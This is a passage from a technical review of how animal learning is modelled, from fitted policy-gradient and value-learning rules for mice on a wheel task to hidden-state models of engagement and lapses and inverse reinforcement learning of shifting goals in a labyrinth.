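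In all 13 mice, the fitted learning rate was higher for the bias than for the stimulus weight. The fitted baselines were often negative, and the positive ones were above 1, so in those fits a correct turn made the mouse less likely to repeat it. Ashwood and colleagues conclude that mice do not update their policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The unequal learning rates are weak evidence for this, because the steepest direction depends on the scale used for contrast. Coding full contrast as 100 instead of 1 would change that direction without changing the mouse's behaviour. The baselines are better evidence about single trials, though their effect cancels on average.

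The same model worked for 19 rats on a harder task. Each rat heard two tones separated by a delay and poked its nose into one of two ports to report which tone was louder. After 6,000 trials, most of the rats were right only 55 to 70% of the time. The fit without baselines attributed most of the change in the weights to noise, but adding baselines attributed most of it to learning for the majority of the rats.

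### Policies or values

Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, studied 31 mice from the International Brain Laboratory, each with about 12,700 trials over a median of 22 days. All the mice had eventually learned the task, so the results may not apply to mice that fail. They first asked whether a policy-gradient rule describes the mice better than temporal-difference learning, the family of value-learning rules that includes the delta rule. Their temporal-difference model stores one value for turning left and one for turning right. It combines these values with an uncertain belief about which side the grating is on, then uses a prediction error to correct the value of the chosen turn.

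The policy-gradient model had a significantly higher likelihood than the temporal-difference model. Geadah and Pillow show that the two models' policies are mathematically equivalent, so telling them apart requires looking at how a mouse's policy changes, not at its behaviour on any one day. Some of the policy-gradient model's advantage could come from how it handles randomness. It lets the weights drift freely on every trial, whereas the extra variation in the temporal-difference model comes from the mouse's noisy perception of the grating and grows with the stored values. Geadah and Pillow tested one standard value-learning model, and a different one might do better.

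They then gave the policy-gradient model separate weights for left and right gratings, for the mouse's previous choice and for the previous correct side, each with its own learning rate and baseline. Across the 31 mice, the baseline was reliably below zero (p < 0.001). The model also allowed the weights to decay between trials, as they would if the mice forgot, but removing this decay did not significantly change the fit.

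If making an error makes a mouse more likely to repeat it, accuracy should drop just after an error. Geadah and Pillow found this in the raw choices, where accuracy on the trial after an error was considerably lower than in shuffled data. The training protocol could produce part of that drop without any learning, because it tends to repeat a grating that the mouse has just got wrong. A mouse with a strong left bias fails on a right-hand grating, sees it again and fails again. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, which divides the training of such mice into hidden states, also notes that this protocol can change how often each side appears. In addition, errors are most common early in training, when the next trial is likely to be an error anyway. A cleaner test would use mice that trained without repeated trials.

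Geadah and Pillow also report that mice learn the two sides at different rates. The absolute difference between the left and right learning rates is above zero on average, but this is weak evidence, because an absolute difference is never negative and estimation errors alone would push its average above zero. For stronger evidence, they labelled each mouse's faster side as its preferred side and compared the weights with those from a control that paired parameters with the wrong animals. The weight for the preferred side was higher than in the control for much of training. The left was the preferred side about as often as the right.

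Finally, they let the learning rate drift from trial to trial, which improved the fit. Under the standard training, the average learning rate fluctuated at first and later rose, but it fell in a different group of mice that saw every contrast from the first day. Geadah and Pillow connect this with the theory that animals should learn faster when the world seems to be changing, as it does when training keeps adding new contrasts. They also report a correlation of 0.92 between the average learning rate and average accuracy under the standard training, but two averages that rise over the same weeks will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

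Changes in the fitted learning rate could also reflect changes in how much a mouse values the reward. REINFORCE multiplies the learning rate by the reward, so, as Geadah and Pillow point out, changing either can have the same effect. A mouse whose fitted learning rate doubles may be learning twice as fast from each drop, or each drop may matter twice as much to it. The shrinking drop size does not explain the rise, because the model still codes each reward as 1, so smaller drops should lower the fitted rate. Thirst, interest in the task and familiarity with the apparatus could all contribute, and their effects cannot be distinguished from a real change in learning using choices alone.

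### Replacing the formula with a network

Researchers wrote all of these rules in advance as equations. In *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) keep the logistic policy but use a neural network to compute the change in its weights, Δw, from the current weights, the grating, the mouse's turn and the reward. They fit the network by maximum likelihood. One version is feedforward and uses only the current trial. The other is recurrent and also uses information from earlier trials. On simulated mice that learned by REINFORCE, the feedforward network recovered the main features of the rule, including the absence of learning after errors.

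Liu and colleagues trained the networks on some of their 12 mice and scored them on the others, using the first 10,000 trials of each. The table below converts the published totals to scores per choice, based on 120,000 held-out choices. The tinyRNN is a small recurrent network from earlier work that predicts choices directly, without weights or a learning rule.

| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Per choice |
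|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | −83,178 | −0.693 |
| REINFORCE, baseline not allowed below zero | −68,532 | −0.571 |
| REINFORCE | −60,576 | −0.505 |
| tinyRNN | −60,564 | −0.505 |
| Feedforward network | −60,360 | −0.503 |
| Recurrent network | −59,892 | −0.499 |

The recurrent network's advantage is consistent across mice, and Liu and colleagues found it significant against every rival, but it is tiny. REINFORCE typically gives the mouse's actual choice a probability of 60.4%, and the recurrent network gives it 60.7%. REINFORCE achieves about 97% of the recurrent network's improvement over a coin flip. Some choices are unpredictable in principle, especially when the grating is too faint to see, and nobody knows how much room for improvement remains. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the models on the first 5,500 or so trials and predicted each mouse's next 500, the models ranked similarly,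 with a log-likelihood of −0.487 per choice for REINFORCE and −0.480 for the recurrent network.

Forbidding a negative baseline worsens the fit by 0.066 per choice, whereas replacing the formula improves it by only 0.006. This is weaker support for the negative baseline than it appears, because the models in this comparison have no noise term and can track a mouse's current habits only through its choices. With a negative baseline, every left turn shifts the weights towards turning left, so the model can follow a run of left turns whatever caused it. Perseveration would make a negative baseline fit better, but so would a slow drift in the mouse's bias or a sudden change of strategy. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the baseline reflects perseveration, forgetting or a fault in the model.

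The networks also suggest that updates were larger when the preceding trials had brought rewards, an effect the formula leaves out. The effect was weaker for earlier trials but still detectable almost 30 trials back. Giving REINFORCE information about the previous trial improved its score only slightly, to −0.504.

Training one network on all the mice together can hide differences between them. When Liu and colleagues simulated a group in which half the animals learned quickly and half slowly, the network inferred an intermediate rule that described neither half. Their simulations indicate that such a mixture does not by itself create the dependence on past rewards, but other differences between mice could. Geadah and Pillow fitted each mouse separately and found that the mice differed widely.

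When Liu and colleagues repeated the training from three random starting points, the networks scored similarly but had somewhat different update rules. The negative baseline, the difference between left and right, and the influence of past rewards appeared every time, so these features are safer to interpret than the exact shape of any one rule.

The networks apply the same rule from the first trial to the last, whereas Geadah and Pillow's results suggest that the rate of learning changes. A recurrent network's memory could account for some of that change, which may be why fitting separate networks to the first and second halves of training did not help. When Liu and colleagues added noise to the weights of simulated mice, with a standard deviation equal to the learning rate, the error in the recovered rule grew about fivefold.

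### Dopamine and the side a mouse learns first

Brain recordings provide evidence about learning that does not depend on fitting choices. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice on a similar wheel task, with all the contrasts present from the first day. Thirty of the mice learned it. Many learned to use the grating on only one side, turning the wheel one way when it appeared and the other way when it didn't. Such a mouse can be as accurate as one that uses both gratings. A mouse's bias in the first days, before it used the gratings at all, predicted which side it would rely on weeks later.

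The researchers also measured dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning actions. In one-sided mice, dopamine came to respond to the grating the mouse used and hardly at all to the other, even on days when the mouse was equally accurate on both sides. Suppressing dopamine release there throughout training kept five mice at about 50% accuracy. In five other mice that were already trained, the researchers triggered dopamine release after errors. This changed later choices only for the grating the mouse used, whereas a drop of water after an error shifted choices on every kind of trial. Dopamine in this region therefore does not act as a general reward signal, and a model with a single r for all the weights cannot represent how its effects differ from those of water.

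To explain these results, Liebana and colleagues built a small network with two layers of adjustable connections. A connection in one layer changes faster when the connection it feeds is already strong, so a small early bias can grow into reliance on one grating. Versions with a single layer produced only balanced learners. This matters for the side-specific learning rates that Geadah and Pillow report, because their logistic policy has a single layer and can represent one-sided learning only by giving each side its own α. If the two-layer account is right, two mice with the same learning rule and the same underlying rates could have quite different fitted values of α because one had a few lucky left turns in its first days.

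Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, trace part of the difference to brain responses that existed before training. They trained mice without repeated trials or a gradual introduction of contrasts, and Geadah and Pillow later used these mice to compare training methods. In a session before any reward was available, dopamine fibres in the dorsomedial striatum already responded to gratings on the opposite side of the body. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about gratings on that side, and stimulating the fibres while a grating was visible improved performance on that grating. Liebana and colleagues recorded from the same region and found no such responses in the first days. They measured dopamine release, whereas Pan-Vazquez and colleagues measured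 activity in the fibres that release it, which may explain the disagreement. Both groups found that an early bias predicts which side a mouse will learn.

The neural evidence is divided on whether mice learn policies or values. The network of Liebana and colleagues learns the value of each turn from prediction errors, so it is closer to the temporal-difference model that Geadah and Pillow rejected than to REINFORCE. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, found support for policy learning in a simpler experiment, in which untrained mice learned that a cue came before a reward. The strength of a mouse's first dopamine responses to reward correlated with how its learned behaviour developed, but not with the development of signals that seemed to encode the value of the cue. These mice did not have to choose between two actions, so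 the result may not carry over to the wheel task. On that task, a two-layer value-learning model and a policy-gradient rule have not yet been compared on the same held-out choices.

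## Do animals learn gradually, or switch between strategies and disengage?

In the learning rules fitted to mice, a single policy produces every choice and changes in small steps. But even trained mice sometimes turn the wheel the wrong way when the grating is at full contrast and easy to see. Psychologists call such errors on easy trials lapses, and in rodents they can occur on 10 to 20% of all trials.

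The usual remedy is to add a constant lapse rate to the model. This assumes that the animal has the same probability of ignoring the stimulus and guessing on every trial, so lapses should be scattered at random through the session. If they come in runs instead, the animal is probably following a different policy during those runs. An analyst who averages over them will misjudge how well the animal has learned and how much it wants the reward.

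### A separate policy for each state

A hidden Markov model with a logistic policy in each state (GLM-HMM, where GLM stands for generalised linear model) assumes that the animal is always in one of a few latent states, each with its own weights for inputs such as the grating's contrast and the previous choice. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to every other state between consecutive trials. The model is called "Markov" because this chance depends only on the current state.

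Suppose a mouse sees only full-contrast gratings and is 95% correct when engaged and at chance when disengaged. After each trial, it has a 3% chance of disengaging if it is engaged, and a 7% chance of re-engaging if it is disengaged. It spends 70% of its trials engaged, in bouts of 33 trials on average, and its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%. A single logistic policy matches that average with a stimulus weight of about 1.5, whereas the weight in the engaged state is 2.9. The mouse would therefore seem only weakly motivated, or about half as sensitive to the grating as it is when engaged, although it performs very well on most trials.

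A model with a constant lapse rate can also produce 81.5% accuracy overall, but it predicts the same accuracy after errors as after correct choices. The mouse with two states is right on 61% of trials after an error and 86% after a correct choice. Geadah and Pillow found lower accuracy after errors during training, as a negative baseline would predict. The two-state mouse shows the same pattern even though it isn't learning. If its disengaged state favoured one side, it would also tend to repeat its wrong turns.

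The fitting program goes through the session twice to estimate the state on each trial. The forward pass uses the choices up to that trial. If there are no earlier choices, the mouse starts with a 70% probability of being engaged. An error has a probability of 5% when the mouse is engaged and 50% when it is not, so after an error Bayes' rule lowers the probability of engagement to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.15), or 19%. If five correct choices came before the error, the probability is 58%. The backward pass adds the later choices, and five more correct ones raise it to 89%. An isolated error is therefore treated as probably a slip by an engaged mouse. After two errors in a row with no other evidence, the probability that the mouse was engaged on the second is only 3%.

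The weights and transition probabilities are unknown at first, so the program starts by guessing them. It then uses the guess to compute the state probabilities, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving.

### Trained mice and people

In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) fitted this model to 37 mice from the International Brain Laboratory that had already learned the wheel task. They used only the first 90 trials of each session, when the grating was equally likely to appear on either side. For every mouse, a three-state model predicted held-out sessions better than a model with a single policy or one with a constant lapse rate.

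Most mice had one engaged state, in which the grating largely determined the choice, and two states biased to the left or the right. One example mouse was 90% correct when engaged and 60% and 58% correct in the biased states. The median mouse spent 69% of its trials engaged. The engaged state lasted a median of 24 trials, and the biased states lasted 13 and 12. If mice instead lapsed at a constant rate of 20%, a run of lapses would last only 1.25 trials on average. Mice switched state at least once in 83% of the sessions.

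A single policy predicted 78% of choices correctly. The three-state model predicted 4.2 percentage points more than that, and 2.8 points more than the constant-lapse model. These percentages slightly overstate its advantage, because the held-out trials were scattered and the model could infer the state on each one from the choices before and after it. In a comparison on whole held-out sessions, which avoids this problem, the three-state model typically gave the example mouse's actual choice a probability about 6% higher than the constant-lapse model did.

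In a second task, 15 mice judged whether a light flashed faster or slower than 12 times a second. A four-state model described their choices best, and many mice began a session in a biased state and became engaged only after 50 trials or more. Ashwood and colleagues also fitted models to the choices of 27 people who judged which of two displays of moving dots moved more coherently. Models with two or three states described 24 of them better than a model with a constant lapse rate did, but improved the probability of each choice by less than 1% on average. In the two-state fits, people used the dots in both states, and the states differed only in which answer people favoured. The human data therefore support a changing bias but offer little evidence that people disengaged.

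### Jumps and drift during training

Those mice had finished training, so their data cannot show whether learning is gradual. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* applies a more flexible model to 134 mice, from their first session until they mastered the basic task. The model adds a state when behaviour changes abruptly, rather than using a number of states set in advance, and the weights within a state can drift from one session to the next.

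Most mice first ignored the grating, then responded to it on one side only, and finally used both sides. This last stage took about 60% of the sessions, and much of the improvement in it came from slow change within states. New states became rarer as training went on, and most appeared at the very start of a session. Sensitivity to the grating grew through both sudden and gradual change, whereas biases changed mainly when a new state appeared.

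Early biases did not predict later ones. Of 56 mice that suddenly began to use the grating on one side, 31 had previously shown a bias in the same direction and 25 had not, consistent with chance. Liebana et al. and Pan-Vazquez et al. both found that an early bias does predict which side a mouse will learn. The training method may explain part of the disagreement. The standard protocol repeats gratings, which discourages a mouse from keeping its bias, and Pan-Vazquez et al. did not use these repeats.

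The line between sudden and gradual change depends partly on the model. A state can drift between sessions only up to a fixed limit, chosen for the whole group of mice, and a larger change requires a new state. When the researchers removed the drift, the model predicted choices only somewhat worse, but it needed about nine states per mouse instead of five. A model with a single drifting state also did surprisingly well. Disengaged periods were less common than results from trained mice suggest, and one state dominated most sessions.

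Other evidence suggests that some jumps are real. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) reviews experiments in which the rules change without warning. Animals' performance often jumps, and prefrontal cortex activity changes rapidly at the same time, even when the rule is new to the animal.

### Mixed strategies in reward tasks

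Switching also affects the learning rates that researchers estimate from reward tasks. In *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) trained 21 mice to turn a wheel left or right. One direction was always rewarded and the other never was, and the rewarded direction changed after a block of at least 15 to 25 trials. A mouse that repeated every rewarded turn and switched direction after every unrewarded one would be right on 93 to 96% of trials, but after 30 sessions the mice averaged 62%.

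For 20 of the 21 mice, performance varied more from block to block than a single strategy could explain. Le and colleagues therefore assigned each block a latent state, which determines how soon the mouse switches, how sharply, and how often it returns to the wrong side. Each mouse had two to six states. Some resembled gradual value learning, as in the delta rule, and others resembled inference, in which the mouse knows that one side is always good and only has to work out which. A delta-rule model fitted to all the blocks together would give a single learning rate for a mouse that sometimes adjusts slowly and sometimes switches after one failure. The match to value learning or inference is less certain than the variability, because Le and colleagues judged it after the fit from the shapes of the switching curves.

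Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, built the learning rules into the model itself. In their two-step task, a rat first chooses one of two ports. Each choice usually leads to a different water port, but 20% of the time it leads to the other choice's usual water port. One water port gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap without warning. A rat that is rewarded after a rare transition should switch its first choice next time, because the other choice usually leads to the water port that just gave the reward. A rat that only repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again.

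Venditto and colleagues' model contains several learners, including one for each of these strategies and others that repeat or avoid earlier choices regardless of reward. All the learners update their values throughout the session, and the latent state determines how much weight each has in the choice. They simulated a rat that switched between planning, habit and a side bias. When they fitted a model with fixed weights to its choices, the result was an even mixture of the three, and the estimated learning rates were wrong.

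Using three states in the model instead of one raised the typical probability it gave to the actual choices of 20 real rats by 1.15 percentage points. Rats usually began a session by seeking out the water port they had not visited recently. They then relied more on reward, and towards the end they repeated their choices more and used reward less. The median weight on reward-based planning rose from 0.78 in the first state to 1.47 in the second. Part of that rise comes from labelling, because Venditto and colleagues called whichever of the two later states had the higher weight the second one.

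In a learner model, this weight corresponds to βρ, the product of inverse temperature and reward sensitivity. If it measured desire, rats would want water less at the start of a session, when they are thirstiest. In the four rats with recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating outcomes, neural responses to reward and no reward differed most in the first state. The neural response therefore fits the rats' thirst better than the weight inferred from their choices does.

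None of these fits shows whether an animal keeps learning while it is disengaged. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) models people as switching between an engaged state, in which learned values affect their choices and response times, and a lapsed state, in which they do not. It assumes that learning continues in the same way in both states. If people stop learning when they lapse, the model will include learning that did not happen, and its estimate of the learning rate may be wrong for the engaged periods too.

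### Real states or slices of a smooth drift

A hidden Markov model will divide behaviour into states even if engagement rises and falls smoothly. To test this, Ashwood and colleagues compared their three-state model with PsyTrack, a model whose weights drift from trial to trial. The three-state model predicted held-out trials substantially better for all 37 mice. When they simulated mice whose weights drifted smoothly, the two models scored about the same, so drift of that kind would not have produced such a clear advantage.

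This is good evidence against one form of drift, but it does not establish that there are exactly three states. Adding a fourth and a fifth state still improved the predictions slightly. The fourth tended to split the engaged state into two versions with slightly different biases, which might happen if the model were dividing a continuously varying bias into discrete states. Engagement could also switch abruptly while bias drifts.

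*Diurnal rhythms of choice* fits another hidden Markov model to rats' choices and response times, and finds states similar to those of the GLM-HMM. This adds little evidence that the rats switch between discrete states, because both models assume in advance that the states are discrete.

Measurements that were not used to fit the model are more informative. For all 37 mice, response times were distributed differently in engaged and disengaged states, and the longest responses came from the disengaged states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that, in mice ranging from drowsy to highly aroused, arousal and spontaneous movement predict performance state. These results show that the inferred states correspond to something in the animal, but not that the states are discrete, because an animal whose engagement drifted smoothly would also respond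 more slowly when less engaged.

The better test is whether such a measure jumps at the trial where the choices suggest a switch. In an example session from Venditto and colleagues, the pauses between trials changed in clear steps that lined up with the inferred states. Across their rats, smooth change over the session explained 12% of the variation in these pauses, and the inferred state explained a further 2%. The inferred state also helped explain orbitofrontal activity, but again contributed less than elapsed time. These results give some support for abrupt changes, but slow change accounts for more of the variation. Pupil size, recorded throughout each session and aligned to the inferred switches, would allow the same test in the mice.

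An even stronger test would be to intervene in the brain and check whether the animal then switches more or less often. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* identifies a brainstem region that controls when monkeys move between states of higher and lower willingness to pursue a reward. Recent events may also cause switches. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* fitted a model with two engaged and two disengaged states to data from 123 mice, and linked the switches to past choices, rewards and the side of the stimulus. If rewards change both the policy within a state and the chance of leaving it, a model that includes only one of these effects will attribute some of the other to it.

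### Lapses as exploration

Even if lapses come in runs, the animal may not have stopped trying. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, argue that rats lapse because they are unsure what each action is worth and sometimes test the one that seems worse. Their rats judged whether a train of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. Water was available on the right after a fast train and on the left after a slow one.

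The rats lapsed on 21% of trials with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both. To test whether two signals hold a rat's attention better than one, the researchers added trials with both signals in which the flashes carried almost no information. Lapses rose again on these trials, although the signals should have been just as noticeable.

They then changed the amount of water at the right-hand port. A rat that ignored the stimulus on some trials would choose the right port more often when it gave more water, and so make fewer errors on fast trains but more on slow ones. Instead, a larger reward on the right reduced lapses on fast trains and a smaller one increased them, while lapses on slow trains stayed the same. These two versions used only three rats each. A third version, with five rats, rewarded wrong left turns on fast trains half the time, and again only the lapses on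 fast trains changed.

On occasional trials in the same sessions, a light showed the rat where the water was. The rats were correct on about 99% of these trials, whatever the size of the reward. This is hard to reconcile with long periods of general disengagement, although the light may have recaptured the rats' attention. The experiments are more direct evidence that lapses depend on the value of a particular action than that rats lapse in order to learn.

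Evidence from two monkeys connects lapses with learning. In *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses*, the monkeys lapsed more in sessions where the last outcome more strongly influenced their next choice (r = 0.44 over 147 sessions). Fatigue should have produced the opposite pattern. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, a study of 152 rats, offers an explanation that requires neither exploration nor disengagement. A bias from earlier trials can carry over into how a rat weighs new evidence, causing errors that look like lapses.

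Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge that their states could reflect periods of exploration, so both accounts may be partly right. Repeating the reward experiment with enough trials to fit latent states could help distinguish them. If a larger reward on the right changed errors in the biased states only for stimuli for which a right turn was correct, the animal would still be using the stimulus in those states, whereas a change in errors on both sides would mean it was guessing.

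A state's name can't show whether an animal is exploring or has disengaged. *16p11.2 duplication and NMDA receptor antagonism have distinct impacts on reward learning* uses a hidden Markov model that labels mice as exploring or exploiting, and requires every mouse to pass through exploration before it can settle on a different option. The model would therefore also label a mouse "exploring" if it abandoned an option because it had lost interest.

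Some neuroscientists use the fitted states to discard trials. *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making*, for example, removes periods of low performance from most of its analyses of neurons during a maze task. This is reasonable for studying how the brain performs the task. But it can remove evidence needed to infer what an animal values, because a mouse that has drunk enough water may show it only by ignoring the grating.

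## Can changing goals be inferred from an animal's movements?

A mouse at the wheel can only turn it left or right, so its choices reveal little about what it wants besides water. A mouse that can walk freely might go to a water port, return to its nest or wander through places with neither, so its route is evidence of its current goal. Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate rewards from such routes, and recent versions let the reward change while the animal is moving.

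### A night in the labyrinth

Much of this work uses recordings that Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues made for *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021). They connected a mouse's cage to a maze in which the path from the entrance forks six times before it reaches a dead end. This gives 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes. One dead end had a water port, which released a small drop when the mouse poked its nose in, at most once every 90 seconds. Each mouse was free to come and go for seven hours in the dark, while an infrared camera filmed from below. Ten mice were thirsty and could get water only from the port. Ten others had water in their cage and got none from the port. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded one of these because it barely entered the maze.

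Without training, all ten thirsty mice found the water port within 2,000 seconds and in fewer than 17 trips into the maze. After about ten drops of water, they made roughly a third as many wrong turns on the way to the port as they had at first. Late in the night, about 75% of their walks from the entrance to the water followed the shortest path, six steps long.

Water explains only a small part of what the mice did. The thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze on a direct path to neither the port nor the exit. The mice with free water spent 95% of their time in the maze not heading for the exit. A model that codes a drop of water as 1 and everything else as 0 cannot explain this behaviour.

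### Goal maps with changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, estimate the missing rewards from the routes. Their method, DIRL, assumes that the mouse's reward is a mixture of a few goal maps. A goal map gives every node a fixed reward, for example a high one at the port and almost none elsewhere. With two maps, the reward at node s after t seconds of a trip is

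r(s, t) = w₁(t)u₁(s) + w₂(t)u₂(s)

where u₁ and u₂ are the maps and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. For a trip of 20 seconds, estimating a separate reward for every node in every second would take 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights take 294. The weights follow a random walk, as in PsyTrack, so the fit favours slow changes.

To predict which way the mouse will turn, the model also has to work out where each turn leads. It does this by soft value iteration, using two equations for the rewards at a given second:

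Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′)

V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the node that action a leads to, and the sum runs over the actions available at s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of distant rewards. V is a "soft" maximum, somewhat higher than the value of the best action. The program starts with a guess for V, computes Q for every action at every node, uses the results to update V, and repeats until the values settle. Each round spreads the port's value one node further back towards the entrance. A softmax turns the Q values into probabilities. If three exits from a junction have values of 2, 1 and 1, the mouse takes the best one 58% of the time.

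The fitting program starts with random maps and weights. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the recorded moves more probable, with a penalty on large rewards. Then it holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty on abrupt changes. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow chose the number of maps, the discount factor and the strength of the penalties mainly by how well the model predicted held-out trips. On simulated trips with known rewards, the method recovered the maps and weights accurately.

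### Water, home and exploration

For the thirsty mice, the fit produced a "water" map with a large reward at the port and a "home" map with a large reward at the entrance. The weight on water started high and fell while the weight on home rose, and home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. The mice with free water also had a home map. Their other map, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow call an "explore" map, gave some reward to nodes all over the maze, a large reward to one node near the entrance, and very little to home.

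DIRL predicted held-out trips much better than two methods that assume a fixed reward. When DIRL simulated 200 trips by thirsty mice, 191 reached the port within eight steps, compared with 199 of 200 real trips. None of the trips simulated by the fixed-reward methods reached it.

However, this result is partly due to how the researchers selected the trips. All the trips in a fit share one set of weights, so the method needs over a hundred trips that follow a similar course. Each mouse made more than a hundred trips, and the researchers grouped these by similarity and analysed the largest group, which contained 200 trips for the thirsty mice. Of these, 199 reached the port within eight steps, so almost all were direct walks to water, and a water map was close to inevitable. The researchers also extended short trips by adding time at home, which raises the inferred reward of home towards the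 end, although few trips needed much added time.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow suggest that the water weight falls because the mice become satiated and tired. But at that point in a trip a mouse has had at most one small drop, and it will return for many more during the night. The port is also empty for the next 90 seconds, so even a very thirsty mouse has a reason to leave. DIRL cannot represent this reason, because at every second it computes the policy as if the current reward would last. A mouse that planned all along to drink and then go home would therefore appear in the fit to stop wanting water.

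### Drift or switches

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) replaces the drifting weights with a few discrete intentions. In its method, HIQL, each intention has its own reward function, and a Markov chain governs the switches between them, as in the GLM-HMM fits to the wheel task. Zhu and colleagues applied HIQL to the same groups of trips as DIRL. With two intentions, the thirsty mice alternated between "thirsty" and "tired", and the others between "exploring" and "tired". HIQL predicted held-out trips better than DIRL in both groups, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that changes of intention are better described as abrupt than as gradual.

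This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. On a simulated grid, HIQL outperformed DIRL even with a single intention, when it could not switch, so some of its advantage comes from how it solves for the reward. HIQL also lets each trip switch at its own time, whereas DIRL applies one set of weights to every trip. If three mice turn for home abruptly after four, six and eight seconds, the shared weights that best fit all three will change gradually between four and eight seconds, although no mouse changed gradually. A fairer comparison would test HIQL against a smooth model with separate weights for each trip.

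Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, keep the discrete switches and make two changes. In their model, SWIRL, the chance of switching depends on where the mouse is, so reaching the port can trigger a new goal. The reward can also depend on the previous node as well as the current one. SWIRL doesn't require the trips to be similar, so they divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps each. They found three modes, which they call water, home and explore.

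In water mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 1.0 for arriving at the port, 0.9 for leaving it and 0.7 for staying there. These values fit the 90-second wait, and they mean that a mouse can leave the port while still interested in water. The mouse probably leaves because it expects no water for a while, not because it enjoys leaving, but the model has to represent that expectation as a reward. Versions of SWIRL that used the last three or four nodes predicted the mice even better and divided their behaviour into nearly the same modes.

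The most recent successor is PRISM, which Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) describe in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. It uses a recurrent neural network to assign a probability to each intention at every step, based on the steps so far. Switching can therefore depend on experience that builds up over time, such as fatigue or repeated failure. In a simulated test, an agent became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier, and PRISM's estimates followed the hidden count of barriers. On the 238 stretches from the labyrinth, with three intentions, PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step and SWIRL's was −0.73, so PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, and SWIRL 48%.

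The comparison may favour PRISM, because the network's input at each step includes the mouse's action at that step. If the test score uses the network's output from the same step, the network can select an intention that favours an action already in its input. Sheng and colleagues do not explain how their score avoids this.

| Method | How the reward changes | Data from thirsty mice | Goals found |
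|---|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Smooth weights, shared by all trips | 200 similar trips | Water, home |
| HIQL | Switches that depend on the current intention | The same 200 trips | "Thirsty", "tired" |
| SWIRL | Switches that also depend on location | 238 stretches of 500 steps | Water, home, explore |
| PRISM | A recurrent network assigns intentions | The same 238 stretches | Water, home, explore |

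The score also does not show how many goals a mouse has. PRISM's score rose from −0.76 with two intentions to −0.65 with three, −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the maze has two obvious destinations, because they judged that the gains were levelling off, and because SWIRL had used three. When they applied PRISM to recordings of people operating robot arms, the score also kept rising, but with five or more intentions the segments became too short to interpret.

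It is still unclear whether goals change gradually or abruptly. The group behind SWIRL has since argued for gradual change in at least some settings. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) object that giving each moment a single label creates artificial boundaries. In their model, several components of behaviour can be active at once, so a mouse grooming its side might combine "grooming" with "turning". They let the mixture vary smoothly when a mouse moves freely in a cage, but for the labyrinth they too assume switching among a set of strategies. Both views could be right if body movements blend into each other while destinations change abruptly. To test this in the labyrinth, researchers would need to compare models of gradual and abrupt change that solve for the reward in the same way and let every trip follow its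 own course.

### What the inferred rewards leave undetermined

A model can predict every move well and still leave much about the reward undetermined. In DIRL, adding the same amount to the reward of every node at a given moment does not change the policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this ambiguity can arise at every time step when rewards vary over time. It proposes extra assumptions to resolve it, such as preferring the explanation in which the reward changes least often. DIRL can show that home becomes more rewarding than water after six seconds, because that compares two rewards at the same moment, but not whether home has become more attractive since the start or everywhere else has become less so.

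The size of the rewards is also ambiguous, because DIRL has no separate temperature. Suppose the mouse that took the best exit 58% of the time starts choosing more carefully and takes it 79% of the time. The difference in Q between the best exit and the others must then rise from 1 to 2, as it would if all the rewards had doubled. By the same βρ identity, a fall in all the inferred rewards late in a trip could mean that the mouse wants everything less or that it is choosing less carefully.

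The discount factor affects the size of the rewards too. The best fit had γ = 0.7 for the thirsty mice, so a single reward six steps away keeps 12% of its value, and γ = 0.99 for the others, so the same reward keeps 94%. Equal reward values in the two groups' maps therefore correspond to very different attractions, and comparing those values would not show which group wanted something more.

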